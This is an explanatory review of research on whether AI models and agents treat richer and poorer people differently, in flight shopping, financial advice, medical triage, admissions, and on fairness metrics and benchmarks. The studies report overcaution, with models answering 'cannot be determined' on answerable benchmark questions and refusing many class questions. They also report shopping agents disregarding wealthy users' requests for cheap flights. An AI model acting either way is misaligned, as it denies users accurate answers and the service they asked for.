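The study also tested agents that could read the user's inbox but not look up the profile. Each inbox had ten emails, two about each trait. The agents showed no significant gap when they could see only the subject lines, which were the same for rich and poor users. When they could read the full inbox, the average gap for flights was about a third as large as when agents could look up the profile.

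The gap was sometimes larger when agents read fewer emails. For flights, Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 after two emails and $59 with access to all ten, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was $175 and $91. Gemini opened both financial emails first in 97% of the trials with a two-email limit, and the researchers suggest that later emails diluted what it had learned from them. The user's wealth was easy to infer because one of these emails mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for a wealthy user and $31,400 in wages for a poor one. A real inbox has thousands of messages and usually less obvious clues, but an agent that remembers what it reads could collect many such clues over time.

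### Who is harmed?

The people most clearly harmed in this experiment are wealthy users who ask for a cheap flight and get expensive recommendations. They can usually afford the mistake, but the agent did not follow their instruction. People who only look wealthy from their records may be harmed more. A bookkeeper on a modest salary might have an inbox full of clients' investment statements, and a recently widowed pensioner might have letters about an estate that is mostly debt. The experiment did not include anyone with misleading financial records.

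Poor users probably gain from cheaper flights if they don't mind an extra stop. Insurance is more complicated, because the plans recommended to richer users tended to have better coverage and lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes). If an agent saved a shop worker with diabetes $40 a month on premiums by choosing a plan with a deductible $2,000 higher, she would save $480 a year but could lose far more if she needed treatment. The small average change for poor users suggests that agents did not often make this problem worse, but a default that favours cheap plans could still be bad for her.

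The PhD recommendations come closest to the usual worry about class bias. Agents tended to recommend higher-ranked programmes to wealthy applicants and fully funded ones to poor applicants. Funding is a sensible priority for someone without savings, but a talented poor applicant might never hear about a better programme she could have got into. The study measured the price and type of the recommendations, so it doesn't show whether they would have left anyone better or worse off.

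Every user in the study had the same catalogue at the same prices, so this was not personalised pricing, in which a seller charges people different amounts for the same thing. The agents also earned no commission. Advertising could add a financial motive. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that chatbots handle sponsored products very differently depending on the user's apparent socioeconomic status.

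The results may not carry over to the products that companies sell. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, and Anthropic and Google did not respond to questions from Bloomberg. The researchers used a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and did not test telling the agents to ignore wealth. Each trial was a single request, so the user couldn't object to the first list. Most real people fall between the experiment's two extremes of wealth and would probably see smaller differences.

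### Financial advice and the questions people ask

Bassignana and colleagues found that richer and poorer people ask chatbots about different things, which could also lead to different advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the effect of the question from the effect of who appears to be asking.

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts each, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. Of these adults, 952 gave usable answers. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death. For each year of a simulated person's life, they picked prompts by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gave advice, and a second model turned it into amounts to spend, save and invest.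 The simulation then applied random changes in pay, employment and investment returns before the next year began.

On average, the advice was better than what the respondents were already doing. Many respondents had little saved, but almost everyone in the simulation who followed the advice had a buffer of more than $10,000 by age 30 and held diversified funds rather than a few individual shares. Better advice matters most for people who can't afford a human adviser. The advice was weaker on job loss, because it led people to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings not to.

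The researchers repeated the simulation with prompts from different groups. Prompts by people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60, or about $46,000. Most of this gap came from advice to hold fewer shares, which also lowers risk, so the advice wasn't necessarily worse. Prompts by people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth, mainly because the model's advice was to save less.

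To separate the two possible causes, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated:

change in share of wealth in diversified funds = D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + S × (the label says woman) + other factors

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. D, which the researchers call demand, measures the effect of what women write. S, which they call supply, measures how the model's answer changes when only the label changes. They estimated D at −0.96 percentage points and S at −0.54. A woman's prompt with a female label therefore led to a recommendation 1.50 points lower than a man's prompt with a male label, and about two-thirds of the difference came from the writing. Race labels had no significant effect.

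The researchers did not run this test for income or class, so nobody yet knows how much of any class difference in financial advice comes from the model. Such a test would be harder to design because a good adviser should take income into account. One option would be to keep the income and savings in each prompt fixed and add a statement about the user's job or upbringing. The sample would also need more people on the lowest incomes. Asking everyone about spending and investing also hides class differences in whether people ask about investing at all, which may matter more in practice.

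More detailed prompts improved some of the advice. When the researchers replaced the respondents' own words with a prompt that listed the person's finances and asked for long-term planning, the simulated people cut their spending less after losing a job. Few people would write such a prompt on their own, but a chatbot could ask for the missing details before it answers.

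## Do language models favour the rich or the poor when judging others?

Language models also judge people who are not using them. A doctor might ask a model which patients need a scan, or a college might have it sort applications. In some tests, models recommend less for poorer people, and in others they strongly favour them. The same model has apparently done both, so differences between models cannot fully explain the mixed results.

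### Whom models assume to be poor

Models often have to guess a person's status from a name, gender or caste. Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, tested these guesses with fill-in-the-blank sentences about money, such as one about how "these people" are often seen in the property market. They wrote 50 sentences, reworded them to make 843, and inserted terms for gender, race, religion and marital status, which produced almost a million test sentences. They then compared how likely each model was to fill the blank with one of nine words for poor or one of nine words for rich:

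poverty association = P(poor) / (P(poor) + P(rich))

A score of 0.5 means that the two are equally likely. The table shows scores for two older open models.

| Term in the sentence | Falcon | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("these people") | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Man | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Woman | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Married | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Divorced | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Single mother | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| White | 0.23 | 0.27 |
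| Jewish | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Muslim | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Combining traits widened the range of scores. In Falcon, "widowed Indigenous woman" scored 0.87 and "common-law white man" scored 0.24. The still older models GPT-2 and BERT showed smaller differences between groups, and BERT showed almost none. But BERT also chose nonsensical words more often, so Arzaghi and colleagues think its apparent fairness may come from a weaker grasp of the sentences.

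These scores may reflect more than prejudice. If a sentence is about how people see women in the property market, a model that answers "poor" may be correctly describing a stereotype. Some of the groups are also poorer on average, so a score of 0.5 for every group would be inaccurate.

Names had a similar but weaker effect. In Falcon, the gap between white men and non-white women was 0.34 when the sentence stated race and gender, and 0.09 when it gave only a name.

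Singh, Keshari and colleagues (2024), in *Born With a Silver Spoon?*, asked six models to guess people's jobs from a name and a city, pairing 400 common names with the ten richest and ten poorest American cities. For White men's names, 88.5% of the guesses were high-income jobs when the city was rich and 60.3% when it was poor. For Black men's names, the figures were 38.7% and 41.3%, so a rich city did not raise the share of high-income guesses. The results for Hispanic names were similar. The paper also says that the city affected guesses about women far more than guesses about men, but its table shows a larger average change for men.

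Caste also affects a model's estimates of how well off people in India are. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o to advise invented people and to estimate their wealth, income and savings, which the prompt did not give. Estimated wealth averaged about 155,000 rupees for the General category (castes outside the official disadvantaged groups), 104,000 for the Other Backward Classes, and 82,000 for both the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes. When the prompt left out caste, the average was 186,000, so the model's default person was at least as well off as someone in the General category.

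Most of the estimates also correlated strongly, above 0.8, with each Indian state's output per person. A lower estimate for a Scheduled Caste profile may therefore reflect a real difference in averages. It could still harm an individual, because a Scheduled Caste engineer with large savings would have to mention them to avoid advice meant for someone much poorer.

The dataset's main finding, that GPT-4o assumed men had 60% more resources than women, needs more caution. The medians differed by only 8%, so a minority of very wealthy profiles produced most of the gap. Assumed wealth rose with age, from about 14,000 rupees at 25 to 699,000 at 70. The gap between men and women shrank to 2.5% when the prompt named a district, and Mahajan concludes that the model relies less on gender when given a person's location. But the profiles with districts were all of young adults, who had little assumed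 wealth, so age may explain much of the change.

Models can also be biased in opposite directions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, asked three Chinese models to invent patients for medical teaching. In national data, 43.2% of people with diabetes had low incomes. Among the invented patients with diabetes, the share was 61.1% for Ernie, 23.1% for Baichuan and 13.2% for Qwen. Students taught with these cases would see too many poor patients with diabetes from Ernie and too few from the other two models.

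### Poorer patients get fewer tests and more referrals

The largest medical audit began as a 2024 preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. Omar, Soffer and colleagues wrote 24 versions of each of 500 invented emergency cases. One version had no social details, and the others each added a label for race, gender, sexuality, income or housing. Nine models answered four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, what tests the patient needed, whether to admit them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment. The study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 covered 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, but the figures below come from the preprint.

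Across all nine models, patients labelled high-income got more testing than the same patients without a label, and patients labelled low-income got less. The researchers scored tests from 0 (none) to 3 (advanced imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan). In Qwen-2-72B, the high-income label raised the average score by 0.22, equivalent to moving 22 in every 100 patients up one level. Only four of the nine models showed a significant difference in testing for any group.

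More testing is not always better care, because a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to unnecessary procedures. The preprint compared each answer with the same model's answer to the unlabelled case, so it shows that income affected the recommendation but does not show which patients got the right tests.

In the audit, models recommended fewer tests for low-income patients but more care for homeless patients, who were probably poorer still. The models rated homeless patients' cases as slightly more urgent and were more likely to recommend admitting them to hospital. GPT-4o's recommendations of a mental health assessment rose by 73.3% when the patient was homeless.

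Mental health referrals also varied most in a later audit using digestive complaints. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented clinic cases in 34 versions each and collected 136,000 answers. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for unlabelled ones, and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. If 20% of unlabelled patients got a referral, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that about 27% of low-income patients got one.

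More mental health referrals could help or harm poorer patients. Poverty raises the risk of depression, and stress can worsen bowel symptoms, so a referral might help. But a patient whose doctor puts her stomach pain down to stress may wait longer for a diagnosis. The audit reports a clear income effect on mental health referrals but describes no matching cut in endoscopies, so it does not show that the referrals delay diagnosis. The researchers also used cases written by a single model and did not test other wordings of the questions.

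Liu and colleagues also found that their three models were more likely to refer low-income and uninsured patients to another hospital. They consider this a possible sign of refusing treatment, although the referrals could also be attempts to find cheaper care. The models rated higher-income patients as having healthier relationships, which is harder to defend. Changing a patient's income changed where the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in five of 19 cases, but this did not consistently favour richer or poorer patients.

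### Blame, class labels and schoolwork

Outside medicine, another part of the study by Singh and colleagues produced the widely quoted result that most models lack empathy for poor people. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 dilemmas in which a poor person does something harsh, then swapped in synonyms to bring the total to 3,000. An example might be a homeless man who breaks into an empty house during a snowstorm. Each model had to decide whether the poor person or the other person was in the wrong. The GPT-4-series model sided with the poor person in 157 cases (5%), and the much smaller Yi-6B in 1,883 (63%).

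This does not show bias against the poor, because none of the dilemmas had a richer person doing the same thing. A model that sides with a homeowner against a poor trespasser might condemn a rich one even more strongly. Surprisingly, three annotators with incomes above $200,000 sided with the poor person more often (46.7% of cases) than three with incomes below $40,000 (36.3%). Judged against the poorer annotators, a model could therefore be too sympathetic to the poor as well as too harsh. However, with three people in each group, the difference may just reflect their individual views.

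Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested 13 models with direct questions about class. They wrote 40 templates and filled each with six pairs of classes, making 240 questions. One template was about whether an employer should hire a person of one class or another for a job with clients, based only on first impressions of their clothes. The rate of biased answers ranged from 0.42% (one answer) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% (81 answers) for Mistral's small model.

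These rates measure how often the models were willing to choose between classes, and the paper does not report which class they chose. Refusing to answer counted as unbiased, and Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the time. A model that always picked the working-class candidate would count as just as biased as one that always picked the upper-class candidate, so the test cannot show whether models favour the rich or the poor.

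The paper does show that bias varies by topic. Models gave biased answers to 25.1% of questions about lifestyle and living standards, but only 2.3% of those about education and 0.3% of those about crime. The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that bias is greatest between distant classes. The rate was 18.9% when the choice was between upper and upper-middle class, and 10.6% when it was between upper and working class.

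*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that teachers expect less of poorer pupils even when their results are equally good, and that these expectations affect what teachers recommend. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) looked for a similar pattern in models' explanations for science and mathematics students in India and the United States. The student's stated income affected the explanations in every model tested and produced more significant differences than any other trait. The paper concludes that models treat income as a sign of ability. A simpler explanation can help a struggling student, but a low family income is poor evidence that a student needs one.

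### Poorer college applicants have an advantage

*Rich Dad, Poor Lad* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite bias in college admissions. The researchers created 30,000 fictional American applicants, using published statistics so that details such as test scores and activities varied with income as they do in real life. Four small open models then acted as admissions officers for 60 real colleges and decided whether to admit each applicant.

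Two details greatly helped poorer applicants: being eligible for a fee waiver, which depends on family income, and being in the first generation of their family to go to college. At equal academic performance, fee-waiver eligibility multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87 when the prompt gave only a college's general level of selectivity. That would raise a 10% chance of admission to between 17% and 39%. At the top of that range, eligibility increased the odds more than moving up a fifth of the academic ranking did.

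Among applicants with the strongest academic records, Gemma admitted 27% of the poorest fifth to highly selective colleges, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth. Llama was an exception because it rejected almost everybody, which makes it hard to tell whether it favoured rich or poor applicants.

Less direct signs of status slightly favoured richer applicants. When postcodes were divided into fifths by income, each step up raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, so the odds were 13% to 36% higher in the richest fifth than in the poorest. Private-school applicants also had a small advantage. A poor applicant who did not know about the fee waiver could therefore miss the large bonus it brought and also be slightly disadvantaged by her postcode.

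The researchers repeated about a tenth of the decisions and asked the models for a short explanation each time. According to the paper's abstract, explaining amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status generally became smaller. The models did reverse many of their earlier decisions, and poorer applicants were more likely than richer ones to go from rejection to admission. First-generation status came up in 66.8% of the explanations and postcodes in 5.1%. In some explanations, the models counted the absence of hardship against richer applicants with weak records.

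### High-status patients lose out

Doctors and hospitals sometimes give wealthy or well-connected patients special treatment, a pattern known in the medical literature as VIP syndrome. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tested whether a GPT-5 model would do the same and found that it favoured lower-status patients instead.

The researchers wrote seven scenarios in which two patients compete for something scarce, such as a faster specialist appointment or a place in a home-monitoring programme. The patients varied in age, race, gender, appearance, job, connections, fame and donations to the hospital. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model had to choose one patient and give each a priority score from 0 to 100. The researchers collected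 30,618 choices on one day in October 2025.

| Patient's characteristic | Compared with | Change in chance of selection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| High-status job | Hourly service job | −19.5 |
| Unemployed | Hourly service job | −2.6 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | −19.4 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | −18.0 |
| Small regular donor | Non-donor | −2.8 |
| Dishevelled appearance | Casual appearance | +3.8 |
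| Professional appearance | Casual appearance | −1.7 |

An executive or lawyer competing with an otherwise identical service worker would therefore be chosen 30.5% of the time instead of 50%. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 0.064, which on its own would turn an even chance into 6%. The two figures differ because the model chose whichever patient the prompt listed first 76.6% of the time, which left less room for status to change the outcome.

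The strongest evidence is of a penalty for privilege, including fame and connections as well as money. The result is not simply a preference for the poor, since the unemployed patient did slightly worse than the hourly worker despite probably being poorer. Race had an even larger effect than occupation, and the model was 30.7 points more likely to choose Indigenous patients than White patients.

### One model, opposite results

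The next table sets out how the main tests differ.

| Judgement | Signs of status | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for emergency patients | Stated income | One patient at a time | More for high-income patients, fewer for low-income ones |
| Mental health referral for digestive complaints | Stated income or unemployment | One patient at a time | More for poorer patients |
| Referral to another hospital in China | Stated income and insurance | One patient at a time | More for poorer patients |
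| College admission | Fee waiver, first generation, postcode, school | One applicant at a time | Large advantage for poorer applicants |
| Scarce medical services | Job, donations, connections | Forced choice between two patients | Large disadvantage for high-status patients |

Two of these tests appear to have included the same model. In the emergency cases, Qwen-2-7B recommended more testing for high-income patients. In the admissions test, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by at least 1.59 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2. Both tests stated the person's circumstances explicitly and asked about one person at a time. If the two versions were the same, differences in post-training or model generation can't explain why one result favoured the rich and the other the poor.

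The most likely remaining reasons for the difference are the task and the exact wording of the status label. The comparison is only suggestive, because "high-income" and "eligible for a fee waiver" are different cues and the two teams measured different outcomes. But it makes it unlikely that any one of the other explanations accounts for the whole difference.

### Stated class and hints of class

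Models might favour people whom the prompt openly identifies as disadvantaged but still be prejudiced against people who show subtler signs of poverty. The admissions results fit this idea, because fee waivers helped applicants and poor postcodes hurt them, but they don't prove it. Colleges consider first-generation status, so a model could have learned that it counts in an applicant's favour. A postcode suggests poverty only if the model has learned about the area, and small models may not have learned about many areas.

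*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* asked models to invent a person's profile from either a name or a stated race. Given names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Black people as lower class more often than it did any other group. When race was stated, it described 42% of Black people as upper class, compared with 8% of Asian people, but it refused every request about White people and Black men. The study had only 50 profiles per racial group. GPT-4o mini shifted in a similar direction, describing 50% of Black people as lower class when given names and 14% when race was stated.

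This experiment isolates the effect of explicit cues, but it measures which class a model assigns to a racial group, not how the model treats someone described as poor. In Falcon and Llama 2, stating race and gender strengthened the stereotype instead of reversing it. Post-training could have trained the later models to avoid a stereotype when a prompt names the group, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

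Openly labelling someone as poor evidently doesn't guarantee favourable treatment. The emergency, digestive and Chinese audits all included the patient's income, and poorer patients still got fewer tests or more referrals elsewhere.

Tests with only implicit cues would help to complete the comparison. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this with schoolwork in mathematics, programming and essays, by varying the writing style, giving no information about the student and comparing the marks. It cites earlier research in which essay-scoring models picked up clues to students' backgrounds from style alone. Mathematics is particularly useful for this test because a correct solution deserves the same mark in plain or polished English, while a marker might reasonably reward elegant prose in an essay.

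### Choosing between two people

When two patients have equal medical need, any other detail can act as a tiebreaker. Gandhi and Balas think that forcing the model to choose probably exaggerated the effect of status in their test, because it could not suggest a coin toss or ask a doctor to decide. A model that only slightly preferred the service worker in each case could still select that patient much more often.

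The priority scores provide some evidence that the preference is more than a tiebreaker, since high-status patients scored 16.7 points lower out of 100 than service workers. But the model gave the scores in the same answer as its choice, and the chosen patient had the higher score 95.1% of the time. The model may have adjusted the scores to fit its choice.

Models also seem to give fewer biased answers when they can decline to answer. The test by Kumar and colleagues also asked models to choose between two people, but let them refuse or challenge the question. OpenAI's two models, one of them GPT-5, gave biased answers to only 5% to 7% of the questions. The two tests can't be compared precisely because one used class labels and the other used jobs and donations.

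A model can favour poorer people even when it isn't forced to choose between people, as happened in the admissions test, where applicants were judged separately. None of the audits described here tested the same model on the same people both singly and in pairs, so it remains a reasonable guess that the format affects the results.

### Post-training and newer models

Post-training could create a preference for poorer people if raters reward answers that protect disadvantaged groups. This could explain the GPT-5 result, since a model that only copied human behaviour might have favoured donors. Gandhi and Balas consider this possibility but warn that their test cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of the original training data or the model's interpretation of the prompt. The training data could also contribute, since text on the web contains plenty of hostility to bankers and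 chief executives. In the test, a chief executive did worse than a surgeon, though both did much worse than a service worker.

Kumar and colleagues credit Anthropic's low rate of biased answers to targeted safety training. However, they compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than safety training. None of these audits isolated its effect by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training.

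Whether a model favours the rich or the poor does not depend simply on its age. The small models in the admissions test were of the same generation as those in the emergency audit, yet they favoured poorer applicants. Omar and colleagues found bias in both large and small models. Arzaghi and colleagues gave models of different ages the same test and found stronger stereotypes in the newer ones, but these were also much larger, so age alone may not explain the difference.

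### When helping the poorer person is the right answer

The question put to the model is the best-supported explanation, because several studies changed the question while keeping the models and the people being judged the same. In the emergency audit, the homeless label affected mental health assessments far more than urgency. In the test of scarce medical services, the penalty for a high-status job appeared in all seven scenarios but was greatest for a financial support package from a hospital foundation, where the odds ratio was 0.014, compared with 0.064 overall.

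In that scenario, financial need was a sensible reason to choose the service worker. The prompt specified that the patients' clinical needs were equal, but not that their financial needs were, and a hedge fund manager probably has less use for a grant. Financial need is a much weaker reason to give someone a faster specialist appointment, particularly when the prompt specifies that both patients would benefit equally.

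Admissions officers also have legitimate reasons to consider hardship. Many American colleges practise holistic review, which considers an applicant's circumstances as well as grades and test scores. A good score from a student who worked evenings and had no tutor may be more impressive than the same score from a more advantaged student. Nghiem and colleagues therefore regard some of the models' preference for poorer applicants as appropriate, but they object that the models applied it too rigidly and turned down strong applicants who had no hardship to report.

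Medicine also has more than one defensible standard. If doctors should consider only clinical facts, a patient's job should not affect the choice. If they should give some priority to the worst off, the service worker has a better claim than the executive. A hospital could adopt either rule and explain it to patients, but the model applied its own mixture without stating a rule. Giving priority to the worst off would not explain why it ranked an unemployed patient below an employed one.

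## How is socioeconomic bias measured, and how reliable are the tests?

The tests that found models favouring the rich or the poor used different markers of poverty: a stated income, a surname, a fee waiver or a postcode. The choice of marker affects how much bias a test finds. Researchers also disagree about what counts as fair, and a model can satisfy one definition while failing another.

### Substitutes for class

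Most collections of speech, text and images do not record the social class of the people in them. Researchers therefore use proxies for class, each of which puts some people in the wrong class.

| Substitute | Advantage | People it tends to misplace |
|---|---|---|
| Average income of a postcode or district | Available for anyone with an address | Poor households in rich areas, rich households in poor ones |
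| Education | Easy to ask about, seldom changes in later life | Graduates in low-paid work, prosperous builders who left school at 16 |
| Occupation | Reflects prestige as well as pay | Homemakers, people living on inherited wealth |
| Self-placement on a ladder | One question, less intrusive than asking about pay | People who compare themselves only with their neighbours |
| Name | Easy to vary in a test | People whose names suggest ethnicity more than class |

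Cercas Curry and colleagues reviewed language-technology papers and found that nine measured socioeconomic status by income and five by education, while many relied on census figures for an area. They recommend that researchers who recruit participants ask about objective circumstances, or at least use the self-placement ladder. Social media profiles are a poor alternative because people are more likely to mention their job if it is prestigious. Feminist scholars have criticised classifications based on income and occupation because a woman who runs a household without pay has neither.

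Area averages let researchers estimate household incomes without asking about them, but they can misclassify individual households. Suppose five households share a postcode and have incomes of £14,000, £18,000, £22,000, £26,000 and £120,000. A researcher who counts incomes below £30,000 as low and uses the mean, £40,000, would classify none of the five as low-income, although four are. Using the median, £22,000, would classify those four correctly but would also count the richest household as low-income.

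Studies that compare area figures with household incomes find a lot of this misclassification. *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, an American study, found a correlation of only 0.232 between having an above-median income and living in an above-median census tract, a small statistical district. For counties, the correlation was 0.157. If half of households and half of tracts are above the median, a correlation of 0.232 means that classifying households by tract puts about 62% of them in the correct half, compared with 50% by chance.

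Hanley and Morgan (2008), in *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income*, used tax records from British Columbia to sort households into ten income groups. The area-based income measure placed 37% of households within one group of the correct one, compared with 28% expected from random sorting. Area measures can also hide poverty. *Agreement between aggregate and individual-level measures of income and education* compared the incomes that three groups of patients reported with the averages for their areas. In every group, significantly more patients reported incomes below $20,000 than expected from the area figures.

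Some results are better. *The use of income information of census enumeration area as a proxy* found fair to moderate agreement between household and area income, with a correlation of 0.49. The relationship between nutritional status and income did not differ significantly between the two measures. An area average can therefore show a broad pattern even if it is wrong about many households.

The main danger for an auditor is that misclassification makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a system makes errors for 20% of poorer people and 10% of richer people, and the auditor sorts people by census tract with 62% accuracy. The group labelled poorer is then 62% poor and 38% rich, so its error rate is 0.62 × 20 + 0.38 × 10, or 16.2%. The group labelled richer has an error rate of 13.8%. The measured gap is 2.4 points instead of the true ten, and a small study could easily miss it. This calculation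 assumes that the system responds to the household and not to the area. If a lender marks down everyone in a postcode, the area average is the right measure.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Once auditors have two groups, they need a definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires a model to accept the same share of each group:

P(accepted | richer) = P(accepted | poorer)

Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group:

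P(accepted | qualified, richer) = P(accepted | qualified, poorer)

Suppose 100 richer and 100 poorer people apply for a course, and 60 of the richer applicants and 30 of the poorer ones are qualified. A model that accepts exactly those 90 people satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts every qualified person in both groups. It fails demographic parity, because it accepts 60% of richer applicants and 30% of poorer ones.

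To satisfy demographic parity with the same 90 places, the model would have to accept 45 people from each group. It would turn away 15 qualified richer applicants and admit 15 unqualified poorer ones. This would fail equal opportunity, because the model would accept all of the qualified poorer applicants but only 75% of the qualified richer ones.

Equal opportunity is more attractive if the measure of qualification is sound. If the poorer applicants look unqualified only because their schools didn't offer the required subject, the formula treats that disadvantage as a fact about the applicants. The formula also ignores unqualified applicants who are accepted, so a model that accepted all 90 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified rich ones would still pass.

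### Fair between men and women, unequal by wealth

Researchers usually apply these formulas to sex or race. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy, Rizou and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models that are fair by sex still favour wealthy people. It used Adult, a popular dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and treated a prediction of high income as the favourable outcome.

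In the records, women were about 36% as likely as men to have a high income. A classifier trained for equal opportunity between the sexes still had a substantial gap. One trained for demographic parity predicted a high income for 25.94% of women and 27.92% of men. A third used conditional demographic parity, which requires similar rates for men and women in the same occupation, and predicted a high income for about 24% of women and 28% of men.

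The Adult dataset has no column for wealth, so the researchers instead used capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares. They called the 5% of people with the highest capital gains privileged and everyone else underprivileged. The table shows how often the third classifier predicted a high income.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by capital gains | 89.80% | 85.85% |
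| Everyone else | 23.74% | 21.94% |
| Everyone else, working longer hours than average | 36.68% | 34.98% |

The sexes are within four points of each other in every row, but the top group is more than 60 points ahead of everyone else. Roy and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, Socio-Economic Parity. Its main condition, which must hold for men and for women, is:

P(favourable) = P(favourable | sex, not in the top 5% by capital gains)

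Two more conditions reward effort, measured by weekly working hours. First, among people outside the top 5%, those who work long hours must do at least as well as those who don't, after a weighting that gives extra credit for effort. Second, the classifier must not make more mistakes in favour of privileged people than in favour of underprivileged people who work long hours, again after weighting. A stricter version applies all of this within each occupation.

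The researchers trained a classifier on the stricter version. Among underprivileged women who worked long hours, the share with a favourable prediction rose from 34.98% to 56.44%, and it was nearly 70% for those working at least 55 hours a week. The overall rates for men (27.84%) and women (24.19%) stayed close.

However, the classifier achieved this partly by predicting a high income for 47.09% of the women who worked long hours but did not have one. The paper calls such errors positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group. That would make sense if the prediction decided who got a place on a training course, but the label in Adult is income itself, so a lender who used these predictions would offer women loans based on money they don't earn.

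The choice of label also weakens the evidence of unfairness. People with large capital gains usually have high incomes, so a classifier that predicts this is often right. Much of the 60-point gap may reflect real differences in income.

Capital gains are a poor measure of class too. The definition counts 95% of the population as underprivileged, including both a cleaner and a surgeon who sold no shares that year. It may detect an advantage for people at the very top, but it can't show whether a model treats poor people worse than the middle class.

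Comparing the overall rate of favourable results with the rate for everyone outside the top group isn't a sensitive test of privilege. Suppose the top group is 5% of people, and a model gives a favourable result to 90% of them and 24% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 24, or 27.3%, only 3.3 points above the rate for everyone else. An auditor who allowed a difference of five points would pass this model despite the 66-point gap between the top group and everyone else.

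Hours worked are an equally doubtful measure of effort. A shop assistant whose manager offers her 20 hours a week may want 40, and someone caring for a disabled parent works many hours that no employer records. Roy and colleagues say they used hours only as an illustration and that other measures could replace them. Any replacement would have to separate effort from opportunity, which is difficult because people with less money often have less choice about how much they work.

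The classifier also seems to have helped women at the expense of men in the same position. The paper reports that, among people working long hours, favourable predictions became 2.1 times as common for underprivileged women as for men. That would put the men's rate near 27%, down from 36.68%. The researchers tested the method on one dataset and acknowledge that it needs testing on others. Their clearest result is that equal rates for men and women do not show whether richer and poorer people are treated equally.

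### Benchmark questions about class

Chatbot developers more often report scores on fixed sets of questions. The best known set is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), from 2021, which covers socioeconomic status along with age, race, gender, disability and other traits. Each item has an ambiguous version, for which the right answer is "unknown", and a version with enough information to answer.

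In a question of this type about class, a barrister and a cleaner might both be in an office when a purse disappears, and the model is asked who stole it. The ambiguous version gives no further facts, while the other version might add that the barrister had the purse in his briefcase. A biased model would blame the cleaner in the first version, and perhaps even in the second.

These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A positive bias score means the errors tend to match stereotypes, and a negative score means they tend to contradict them.

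| Model | Correct, answerable questions | Correct, ambiguous questions | Bias, answerable questions | Bias, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | −0.91% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | −2.00% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.77% | 0.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | −1.84% | 0.10% |

The ambiguous questions now barely distinguish between these models, and a program that always answered "unknown" would also get 100%. The answerable questions exist to catch this, and they have revealed excessive caution. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on an earlier model, reports that accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% and then 72% over successive versions. When Opus 4.8 made a mistake, it almost always answered "cannot be determined" although the text stated the answer. Mythos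 5.1's slightly negative score reflects a similar habit, since the model was a little more likely to avoid a correct answer if it would confirm a stereotype.

Anthropic reports no separate score for class, and an average over many traits can hide a problem with one of them. For example, if a tenth of the questions were about class and had a bias score of 5%, while the rest had a score of −1%, the average would be −0.4%.

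A model could score almost perfectly on BBQ's questions about class and still show class bias elsewhere, for example by recommending a lower salary to a cleaner. BBQ states each person's status openly, so it can't show how a model reacts to working-class phrasing. It also offers "unknown" as an answer, so it can't show which of two equally ill patients a model would choose if it had to pick one. Nor does it measure the price of the flights an agent recommends or how useful the agent's advice is.

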